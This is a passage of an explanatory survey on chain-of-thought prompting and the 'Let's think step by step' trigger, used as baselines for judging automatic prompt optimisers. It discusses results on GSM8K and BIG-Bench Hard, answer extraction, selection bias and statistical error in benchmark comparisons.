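# "Let's think step by step" and other hand-written reasoning prompts as baselines for automatic prompt optimisation

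## What a reasoning prompt is, and how one prompt is compared with another

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text that someone gives it to continue. A reasoning prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. On arithmetic and logic problems, those steps often turn a wrong answer into a right one. Since 2022, researchers have written such prompts by hand, as worked examples or as a phrase as short as "Let's think step by step". They have also used programs called prompt optimisers, which try many wordings on questions with known answers and keep the one that scores best. Unlike the phrase, an optimiser needs computing time and labelled questions, so the useful measure of an optimiser is how much its prompt outscores the phrase. That margin can be a few percentage points, a difference that chance alone can produce.

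### One problem under five prompts

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes this grade-school word problem, slightly reworded here. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? The answer is 6.

Some prompts put a solved question, called an exemplar, before the new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used one about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The table combines the two problems, and its replies illustrate what a model might write.

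| Prompt | What it adds to the question about Beth | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | "The answer is", as the opening of the reply | 6 |
| Plain exemplars | Roger's problem with the bare answer, 11 | The answer is 6. |
| Reasoning exemplars | Roger's problem with its steps: two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | Four batches of two dozen are 8 dozen, or 96 cookies. 96 / 16 = 6. The answer is 6. |
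| Zero-shot trigger | "Let's think step by step." | Beth baked 4 × 24 = 96 cookies. Each person gets 96 / 16 = 6. |
| Optimised instruction | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | Much the same steps |

The steps the model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. A prompt with several reasoning exemplars is a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for most of their mathematics tests. A zero-shot prompt has no exemplars.

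The table simplifies how the trigger is used. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) called the model twice for each question. The first prompt gives the question followed by the trigger, and the model writes out its reasoning steps. The second prompt repeats the question, the trigger and those steps, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. A short program then extracts the first number from that completion.

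In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the optimised instruction in the table by searching through wordings that one language model proposed for another. The instruction serves the same purpose as the trigger, and a person could have written it.

### Why writing the steps helps

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains that the model appends each token to its input before generating the next. Once the model has written "96 cookies", it can use that result in later steps. When it answers directly, it has to multiply, convert dozens and divide before writing anything.

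That matters because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers and each new token passes through them once, so any computation that must happen in sequence has to fit within that depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve (the class AC⁰). With T written steps, and internal vectors that grow slowly with the length of the input, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The paper also reports experiments on tasks that appear to need serial work, such as composing permutations and squaring a number repeatedly. Transformers trained to write out steps needed only a few layers, while those without steps failed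 or needed a great many.

These theorems concern what a network could compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) has similar results and cautions that they do not show that a model learns to use its steps well. There is some direct evidence that trained models do. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on word problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution before the answer, and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes components inside models that attend to earlier steps, such as the words "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

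Extra tokens alone do not seem to be enough. When Wei and colleagues replaced the steps in the exemplars with a row of dots, or put the reasoning after the answer, the exemplars did about as well as plain ones. However, in earlier experiments cited by Li and colleagues, exemplars with incorrect steps still helped. The prompt may get the model to write out steps while the model supplies their content, which would also explain how a five-word trigger can work.

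### Prompt optimisation as a search

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, split a prompt into an instruction, some number of exemplars (possibly none) and the question. An optimiser can change the instruction, the exemplars or both. For instructions alone, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wrote the goal as

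$$\rho^{\star} = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\left[f(\rho, Q, A)\right]$$

Here ρ is an instruction, Q a question and A its correct answer. The score f is 1 if the model, given ρ and Q, produces A, and 0 if it does not. The formula asks for the instruction with the highest expected accuracy over all questions of the kind, including those nobody has collected. No program can compute that expectation, so an optimiser maximises an average over n labelled questions instead:

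$$\hat{\rho} = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\rho, Q_i, A_i)$$

The instruction that scores best by the second formula may not score best by the first. This mismatch causes most of the difficulty in judging optimisers.

Optimisers differ a good deal in detail, but the common loop runs like this:

1. An optimiser model proposes new prompts. It may start from a seed prompt or from a few solved questions, and it may also see earlier scores or wrong answers.
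2. A scorer model answers labelled questions under each proposal. One run of the scorer model on one question is a rollout.
3. The program keeps the proposals with the highest accuracy and returns to the first step, until it reaches a limit on rounds or rollouts.
4. The experimenter runs the final prompt on a held-out test set, labelled questions that played no part in the search.

The same model can serve as both optimiser and scorer. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples for the search. The optimiser revised the prompt using wrong answers from one half of the examples, and the other half, the validation set, was used to choose which revision to keep. The search ran for at most three rounds before the test. Some experiments use the same questions for both revising the prompt and choosing a revision.

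### The two benchmarks

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems like the one about Beth, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Cobbe and colleagues had people write them from scratch. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The team estimated from how often workers agreed on the answers that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them.

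The problems were hard for models in 2021 but no longer are. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) report that a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 95% before any optimisation. A better prompt could therefore add at most 5 points, called the headroom, and broken problems may account for some of those points.

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by 450 authors. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), each task needed at least 103 examples, a score from human raters, and answers that a program can mark by exact match or multiple choice. The best model reported at the time also had to do no better on the task than the average rater. Some of the tasks test language understanding, such as working out a date from a description, and others are closer to algorithms, such as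 evaluating a Boolean expression. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), each task has up to 250 questions and the whole set has 6,511.

Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is not directly comparable with accuracy on GSM8K, because guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K but can score well on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, reports that eight of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five. On a task with two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%, so a prompt that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% started at chance level. Each task is also small, so its score rests on few questions. Wan and colleagues used 20% of the questions for optimisation and 80% for testing, which is 50 and 200 questions for a full-sized task.

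### What a fair comparison needs

Both prompts must be tested with the same scorer model and the same method for reading off the answer. Kojima and colleagues tested direct answering on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need unstated intermediate steps. The model scored 12.7% with an extraction phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with the plain phrase "The answer is". With the trigger, it scored 54.8% and 52.3% under the same two phrases, so the trigger gained 42 points by one method and lost 2 by the other. The 12.7% score is far below chance, most likely because many replies were not in a form that the parser could mark as correct. An optimiser can therefore raise a prompt's score by finding words that make answers easier to parse, which may be useful in practice but does not improve reasoning.

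The final score has to come from the held-out test set, because the score that was used to choose the prompt is biased. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes this bias to selection: the prompt with the highest observed score tends to be one that had favourable questions, so its score on those questions is too high. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes the bias. Held-out data is usually needed in machine learning because a model may memorise its training data, but a short instruction can hardly memorise a few hundred questions.

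Experimenters should also state the search budget, because one method may beat another only by evaluating more prompts. Wan and colleagues allowed each instruction optimiser 32 prompt evaluations on the validation set, which comes to 1,600 rollouts on a 50-question validation set.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline, the prompt against which the experimenter compares the new one. On GSM8K the optimised instruction in the table above beat an empty instruction by 46 points and the trigger by 8, but only the second figure separates the effect of optimisation from that of simply asking for steps. An empty instruction is not quite the same as direct answering, because a model may still write steps unasked. The seed prompt can be a good or poor baseline. Wan and colleagues started every instruction optimiser from "Let's think step by step", so any gain over the seed was a gain over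 a prompt that people use. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument about comparing models, that testing them with unoptimised prompts can mislead.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy p over all questions of a certain kind, and the test set is a random sample of n of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the measured score, its typical distance from the true value, as

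$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 72% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K has a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69.6% to 74.4%. An accuracy of 70% on the 200 test questions of a BIG-Bench Hard task has a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%.

When comparing two prompts, the error of the difference between their scores matters more than the error of either score. If two prompts score near 70% and each is tested on a separate set of 200 questions, the gap between them must be about 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing both on the same 200 questions helps, because an easy set raises both scores. The difference then depends only on the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up a fraction d of the n questions and the prompts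 are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is close to √(d/n). With d at 20%, the gap must be about 6.2 points on 200 questions, or 2.4 points on GSM8K's test set.

Averaging over repeated runs can make the comparison more precise still, since a model that samples its words at random may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large the gap between two typical models must be to be detectable on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap was 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and between 2 and 4 when pairing was combined with averaging over repeated answers.

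An optimiser makes the problem worse because it selects the prompt with the highest score. If eight prompts are all exactly 70% accurate, and each is scored on 200 questions with independent errors, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt appears about 4.6 points better than the group's average, although all eight are equally accurate. The multiplier keeps growing, though slowly, as candidates are added. Hu and Tang give 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. A longer search therefore inflates the winning score more, on top of any real improvement it finds.

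The illusory lead is largest when the candidates' errors are independent. Candidates are usually tested on the same questions and are often paraphrases of each other, so their errors are correlated. Error that all eight share shifts every score equally, so it cannot put one of them ahead. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the illusory lead shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 4.6 points to about 3.3.

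*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) shows the effect of picking the best of several noisy scores in a real search for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. Each run left between 5 and 17 candidates. The candidate with the highest test score seemed to beat the prompt the optimiser returned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting for the selection effect changed the difference to −0.001.

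Real loops also reuse their questions across rounds, which the eight-prompt calculation leaves out. Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored higher. With 16 selection questions, the loop's final score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They then tried scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the gain was still typically off by about 6 points.

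## Worked reasoning examples on grade-school mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, giving it eight solved word problems as exemplars. The model solved 17.9% of the test problems when the exemplars showed only the answers, and 56.9% when they also showed hand-written reasoning steps. This 39-point gain is far too large to be luck, since a gap of 3 or 4 points would already have been significant on a test set of this size.

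The previous record, 55%, was set by a version of GPT-3 trained on word problems, with a second model to judge its solutions. PaLM's 1.9-point lead could be chance, but PaLM needed only eight examples and no extra training.

### Writing and testing the exemplars

Wei and colleagues wrote out the steps that lead to the answer for each of a set of short problems, without trying several versions and keeping the best. These examples took about two steps at most, while GSM8K problems take up to eight, so the model could not solve them by copying an example and changing the numbers.

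The team used these eight exemplars for every mathematics test except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra set, for which they took four solved questions from its training data. They wrote separate exemplars for five commonsense tasks and two artificial ones, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name.

The baseline throughout was a prompt with exemplars that had no written steps. Both prompts contained the same solved questions, so the difference in score came from the steps. The comparison does not show how much of the gain a short phrase without exemplars could have produced.

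The team tested five model families: LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI. The table gives some of their scores on GSM8K and on two parts of MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems. The two parts are SingleOp, whose problems take one step, and MultiArith, whose problems take several.

| Model (parameters) | GSM8K, plain → reasoning exemplars (%) | MultiArith (%) | SingleOp (%) |
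|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (8 billion) | 3.2 → 1.6 | 5.2 → 2.4 | 8.0 → 7.0 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 73.2 → 76.2 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 4.0 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 13.5 → 3.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 90.9 → 88.8 |
| Codex (size not given) | 19.7 → 63.1 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 93.1 → 91.8 |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 41.8 → 46.6 |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 9.6 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 87.9 → 85.6 |
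| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 94.1 → 94.1 |

### When the steps helped

From these results, Wei and colleagues concluded that reasoning exemplars help most under three conditions:

1. The task is hard and takes several steps.
2. The model is large.
3. The scaling curve is relatively flat, meaning that larger models do only a little better than smaller ones when they answer directly.

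GSM8K met all three conditions with PaLM. With plain exemplars, making the model almost 70 times larger raised its score by only 13 points, and adding written steps to the exemplars then raised it by another 39. SingleOp met neither the first condition nor the third. The largest models already solved over 90% of its problems without written steps, and adding the steps either made no difference or lowered their scores by a point or two.

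The authors called these conditions an intuition and drew them from the same experiments they were explaining. The conditions also do not predict every result, since the same exemplars could help one large model and hurt another. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, the steps lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex's from 82.3% to 77.9%, but raised PaLM 540B's from 78.1% to 79.9%. On AQuA, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA lost 4.9 points while PaLM 540B gained 10.6.

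Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with reasoning steps than without them. Their sentences were fluent but did not follow from one another. They also often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read, so some of the drop in accuracy came from unfinished answers rather than wrong ones.

Weak arithmetic also caused wrong answers. Wei and colleagues ran a program that recalculated every equation in a model's steps and used the corrected results in later steps. On MAWPS, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 42.7%, so UL2 had often set up a problem correctly and then miscalculated. For PaLM 540B on GSM8K, the same program added only 1.7 points.

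The team read 45 wrong solutions from the mid-sized, 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to leaving out a step. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter model converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

The size threshold held for the models of 2022 but no longer holds in general. In one test in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model reads who flips a coin and who does not, then says whether the coin is still heads up. With eight exemplars, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 59.9% to 75.3%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of about the same size, fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. Better training can evidently achieve some of what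 once required a much larger model, though not for every model and task.

### How much the author of the exemplars matters

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on who wrote the steps. Two co-authors independently wrote steps for the same questions, and the first author wrote a terser version. The team also drew three sets of exemplars from GSM8K's training data, where hired workers had written the solutions. The table gives the GSM8K scores of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

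| Exemplars | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain, without steps | 6.5 |
| First author | 14.3 |
| Second author | 15.5 |
| Third author | 17.6 |
| First author, terser version | 11.1 |
| Three sets from GSM8K's training data | 12.6, 12.7 and 12.6 |

Every set with steps clearly beat the plain exemplars. The best set scored 6.5 points above the worst, a gap too large to be chance on 1,319 problems and almost as large as the 7.8 points that the first author's steps gained over no steps. The strength of a few-shot chain-of-thought baseline therefore depends on which set is used. An optimiser that started from the terse version could gain 6 points and still only match a prompt that another person wrote without any search.

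The order of the exemplars mattered much less. Shuffling them changed the GSM8K score by about 0.4 points.

Who wrote the steps mattered more on some of the artificial tasks. On the coin task, the first author's steps scored 99.6% and the third author's 71.4%, although the third author's had been the best on GSM8K. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write exemplars that worked, but a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly. Wei and colleagues suggested that a language model could write the steps instead and that these could be tuned on a validation set, which is roughly what a prompt optimiser does.

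### BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, applied the method to a wider range of problems, the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They selected these tasks by applying the filters on size, scoring and human performance described earlier and dropping every task with more than three subtasks.

The filter on human performance kept only tasks on which leading models such as GPT-3 and PaLM could not beat the average human rater by answering directly. A reasoning prompt therefore had plenty of room to improve performance, and its gain on BIG-Bench as a whole would probably be smaller.

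Suzgun and colleagues wrote three exemplars with reasoning steps for each task. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* includes a version of these exemplars, one of which asks for the value of a Boolean expression made up of "True", "False", "not", "and" and "or". Its solution opens with "Let's think step by step", gives the order in which to apply the operators, and then works outwards from the innermost brackets. A prompt like this combines worked examples with the wording of the zero-shot trigger, so its score does not separate their effects.

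Suzgun and colleagues tested PaLM 540B, Codex and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* replots their data and finds that Codex gained the most from the reasoning steps. Its high average came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks. Its gains on the language tasks were mediocre, and some scores fell.

This pattern fits the theory that written steps let a model do work that must happen in sequence. In a nested Boolean expression, for example, a model must evaluate the inner brackets before the outer ones. Many questions about language don't require a series of intermediate results like this.

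The division is not strict. Date Understanding counts as a language task, but its questions involve some calculation, such as finding the date ten days before a given day. In Wei and colleagues' own test, the steps raised PaLM 540B from 49.0% to 65.3% and Codex from 49.0% to 64.8%. They also tested PaLM on BIG-Bench's Sports Understanding task, which involves judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. PaLM scored 80.5% with plain exemplars and 95.4% with steps, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast working without help.

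### Exemplars with broken logic

If exemplars work by teaching a model how to reason, exemplars with wrong steps should make its answers worse. Earlier experiments found that wrong steps did little harm, but critics objected that those experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* repeated the test on all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

The researchers rewrote the steps in each exemplar to be nonsensical or invalid but still end in the correct answer. The new Boolean exemplar shortens "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. It repeats the mistake one line later, and the two errors cancel out. A date exemplar includes the step that if tomorrow is 12 November 2019, then today is 12 November 2018.

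Averaged over the tasks, Codex scored highest with the valid exemplars, slightly lower with the invalid ones, and lowest with direct answering. No prompt was best on every task.

While editing the exemplars, the researchers found mistakes in Suzgun and colleagues' originals for at least three tasks. One exemplar gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. The original prompts had therefore produced their gains even though they contained some invalid logic.

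The researchers wrote each invalid exemplar only once and tested a single model. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, scores varied with who wrote the exemplars, which suggests that another set, valid or invalid, could have scored several points higher or lower. The small lead of the valid exemplars is therefore weak evidence that valid logic helps at all. The larger finding, that exemplars with bad logic still beat direct answering, is better supported because it agrees with the earlier experiments.

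The content of an exemplar still matters. Even the invalid Boolean exemplar opens with "Let's think step by step", gives the correct order of operations, simplifies the expression piece by piece and reaches the correct answer. Wei and colleagues removed more of the reasoning, leaving only an equation before the answer, and lost the benefit. With these exemplars, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K, compared with 14.3% for full steps and 6.5% for none.

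Both experiments support the earlier suggestion that the prompt gets the model to write out steps and the model supplies their content. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* scored only final answers, so it does not show whether Codex's own steps were sound. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA valid exemplars and read its steps for 50 correct answers on GSM8K, and all but one or two came from correct reasoning. They warned that a model can more easily reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are common in BIG-Bench Hard.

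On some tasks, exemplars probably do teach a procedure. Wei and colleagues' exemplars for joining the last letters of the words in a name used only two-word names. With these exemplars, PaLM 540B solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while plain exemplars without reasoning steps failed on both. The worked steps spelled out the whole method, so the model only had to extend it to longer names.

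### BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the newest scores

By 2025, the best models answered almost every question correctly on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Researchers still use the older benchmarks, but sometimes have to restrict the models. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on tasks that included GSM8K and a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard. For these two, they switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, to keep the scores from bunching near 100%.

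BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released in 2025, replaces each of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, such as following a long chain of deductions or keeping track of objects through a long text. It has 200 questions per task, except one task that has 120. At its release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%.

Those two figures are harmonic means over the tasks, which give heavy weight to a model's worst tasks. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran the benchmark and came within one point of the published harmonic means for two models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 7.9% of questions correctly on a single try but had a harmonic mean of 3.1%. The scoring program failed to find an answer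 in 42.9% of the model's replies, so a prompt that only fixed the answer format might have raised its score.

More recent results use the micro average, the share of all questions answered correctly, so they are not comparable with the 44.8%. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 74.4% and the 12-billion-parameter version 53.0%. Gemma 3, an earlier model with 27 billion parameters, scored 19.3%. Gemma 4 had its thinking mode on, a feature Gemma 3 lacks, but the two models also differ in training, so the 55-point difference does not measure the effect of written reasoning alone.

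## The zero-shot trigger "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues gave every model exemplars, with or without steps, so their results did not show how well a prompt without exemplars could work. Kojima and colleagues tested this in April and May 2022, using the same phrase, "Let's think step by step", on every task. Their main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model. The phrase raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the multi-step word problems of MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

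### Two calls for one question

In one MultiArith problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and the task is to find how many days the candy will last if she eats 8 pieces a day. The first of the method's two prompts consists of "Q:", the problem, "A:" and the trigger. The model added 11 and 5 to get 16 pieces, then split them into 8 for the first day and 8 for the second. In the second call, it completed "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" with the correct answer, 2.

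Direct answering takes one call. The prompt puts "The answer (arabic numerals) is" directly after "A:", and the model wrongly answered "3 days". It gave the same answer when shown eight exemplars without reasoning, but answered correctly when shown eight with reasoning. Prompts with exemplars need no second call, because every exemplar ends with "The answer is" and a number, and the model copies that format.

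With the trigger, text-davinci-002 missed some correct answers because its replies were limited to 128 tokens. In a problem about chocolate bars, the model was still setting up an equation when it reached the limit. With exemplars, it solved the same problem in four short sentences.

### Results on twelve datasets

The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-002 with direct answering and then with the trigger. By default, Kojima and colleagues used an extraction phrase fitted to the answer format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", but they also ran most tests with the plain "The answer is".

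| Dataset (questions) | Task | Fitted phrase, direct → trigger (%) | Plain phrase, direct → trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (508) | Easy arithmetic | 74.6 → 78.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| AddSub (395) | Easy arithmetic | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 |
| SVAMP (1,000) | Arithmetic word problems | 58.8 → 62.1 | 58.7 → 63.7 |
| MultiArith (600) | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
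| GSM8K (1,319) | Grade-school word problems | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| AQuA (254) | Algebra with five options | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| Last Letters (500) | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 → 57.6 | not tested |
| Coin Flip (500) | Tracking a coin past four people who may flip it | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| Shuffled Objects (750) | Tracking swaps among three people | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 |
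| Date Understanding (369) | Working out a date | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (1,221) | Everyday knowledge with five options | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |
| StrategyQA (2,290) | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |

The trigger helped most on tasks that the model could hardly do without written steps. Direct answering got one of 500 Last Letters questions right and scored about as well as guessing on AQuA and Shuffled Objects. The easy problems in SingleEq and AddSub don't need several steps, and the differences between the trigger and direct answering there are small enough to be due to chance.

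On CommonsenseQA, the trigger lowered the score under both extraction phrases. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the reference answer is a child's room. The model reasoned that a child's room is in a house, so the car is in a house, and chose "house", though it had answered correctly without the trigger. In other replies, the model listed several options as plausible, and the program counted only the first letter. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of the correct answers and judged the reasoning behind 22% of them incorrect. In some of those, the first option listed happened to be right.

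### The trigger beside worked examples

Kojima and colleagues also ran Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars on text-davinci-002 and tested the trigger on Google's PaLM 540B. The table shows these results alongside PaLM's scores with exemplars, which come from earlier experiments.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith (%) | text-davinci-002, GSM8K (%) | PaLM 540B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 17.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
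| Eight plain exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Trigger | 78.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Two reasoning exemplars | 84.8 | 41.3 | – |
| Eight reasoning exemplars | 93.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Trigger and eight reasoning exemplars | 92.8 | 51.5 | – |
| Trigger, majority vote over 40 replies | – | – | 70.1 |
| Eight reasoning exemplars, majority vote over 40 replies | – | – | 74.4 |

On text-davinci-002, the trigger alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement over direct answering that eight exemplars with reasoning gave. With PaLM on GSM8K, it gave about two-thirds. The trigger also scored far higher than eight exemplars without reasoning, so writing out the steps mattered much more than seeing solved questions.

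The share varies a lot by dataset. On SVAMP, PaLM scored 63.1% both with and without the trigger, and 79.0% with reasoning exemplars.

On GSM8K, PaLM solved 7.7% of problems both with the trigger and with direct answering, 35.3% only with the trigger, and 4.8% only with direct answering. By the paired formula given earlier, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the 30.5-point gain is far larger than chance would explain. Some of the 4.8% were technical failures in which the trigger made PaLM produce endless blank lines.

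The last two rows of the table use self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. Voting over 40 replies added 27 points to the trigger's score, almost as much as the trigger had added to direct answering. Self-consistency needs no labelled questions, but it has to generate 40 replies instead of one for every new question, whereas a prompt optimiser runs its search only once.

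The trigger and reasoning exemplars led to different mistakes on MultiArith. With the trigger, text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right answer and then made it wrong by adding an unnecessary step. In one problem, 15 people go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model worked out that 7 adults pay $35, then added the 8 children to get $43. Unnecessary steps like this accounted for 10% of the wrong answers that Kojima and colleagues examined under the trigger and 2.4% under exemplars. Miscalculation was more common with exemplars, at 26% of wrong answers compared with 8% with the trigger.

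The trigger has a practical advantage over exemplars, which have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put exemplars from CommonsenseQA in front of MultiArith problems, the model scored 27.0%. With the same exemplars, it scored higher on AQuA, at 31.9%, probably because AQuA is multiple-choice, like CommonsenseQA.

### Model size and training

The trigger did little for small models. Kojima and colleagues tried it on eight models with between 0.3 and 13 billion parameters, and none scored above 3.2% on MultiArith. GPT-J, which has 6 billion, answered one problem with "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on up to 25, with nothing after any of the labels. On GSM8K, the trigger also helped larger versions of PaLM more. It raised the 8-billion-parameter version from 2.1% to 2.4%, the 62-billion version from 7.0% to 10.5%, and the 540-billion version from 12.5% to 43.0%.

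Size was not the whole explanation, as the scores of three large OpenAI models on MultiArith suggest.

| Model | Direct answering (%) | Trigger (%) | Eight reasoning exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

OpenAI had not published the sizes of the last two, but it had trained both to follow instructions, and the trigger worked far better on them than on the original GPT-3. On text-davinci-001, the trigger beat the exemplars by 11 points, so which hand-written baseline was stronger already depended on the model in 2022. In tests on newer models, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that prompts without exemplars usually match or beat those with them.

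### How the direct answer is obtained

On Coin Flip, as on StrategyQA, the extraction phrase changed the direct-answering score by about 41 points. The model scored 12.8% with the fitted phrase and 53.8% with the plain one. Guessing would score roughly 50%, so the lower score again suggests that the program could not extract an answer from many of the replies.

The trigger's gain on Coin Flip was therefore 79 points with the fitted phrase and 34 with the plain one. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the written steps contributed. The choice of phrase mattered less on arithmetic, where switching to the plain one reduced the gain from 61 points to 57 on MultiArith and from 30 to 28 on GSM8K.

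Newer models' scores can depend just as much on how a program reads their answers. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, prompted Qwen2.5 7B with exemplars from GSM8K's training set, where each solution ends with "####" and the answer. They then scored each of the model's solutions both by searching for a number after "####" and by asking the model, in a second call, to state its final answer as a number.

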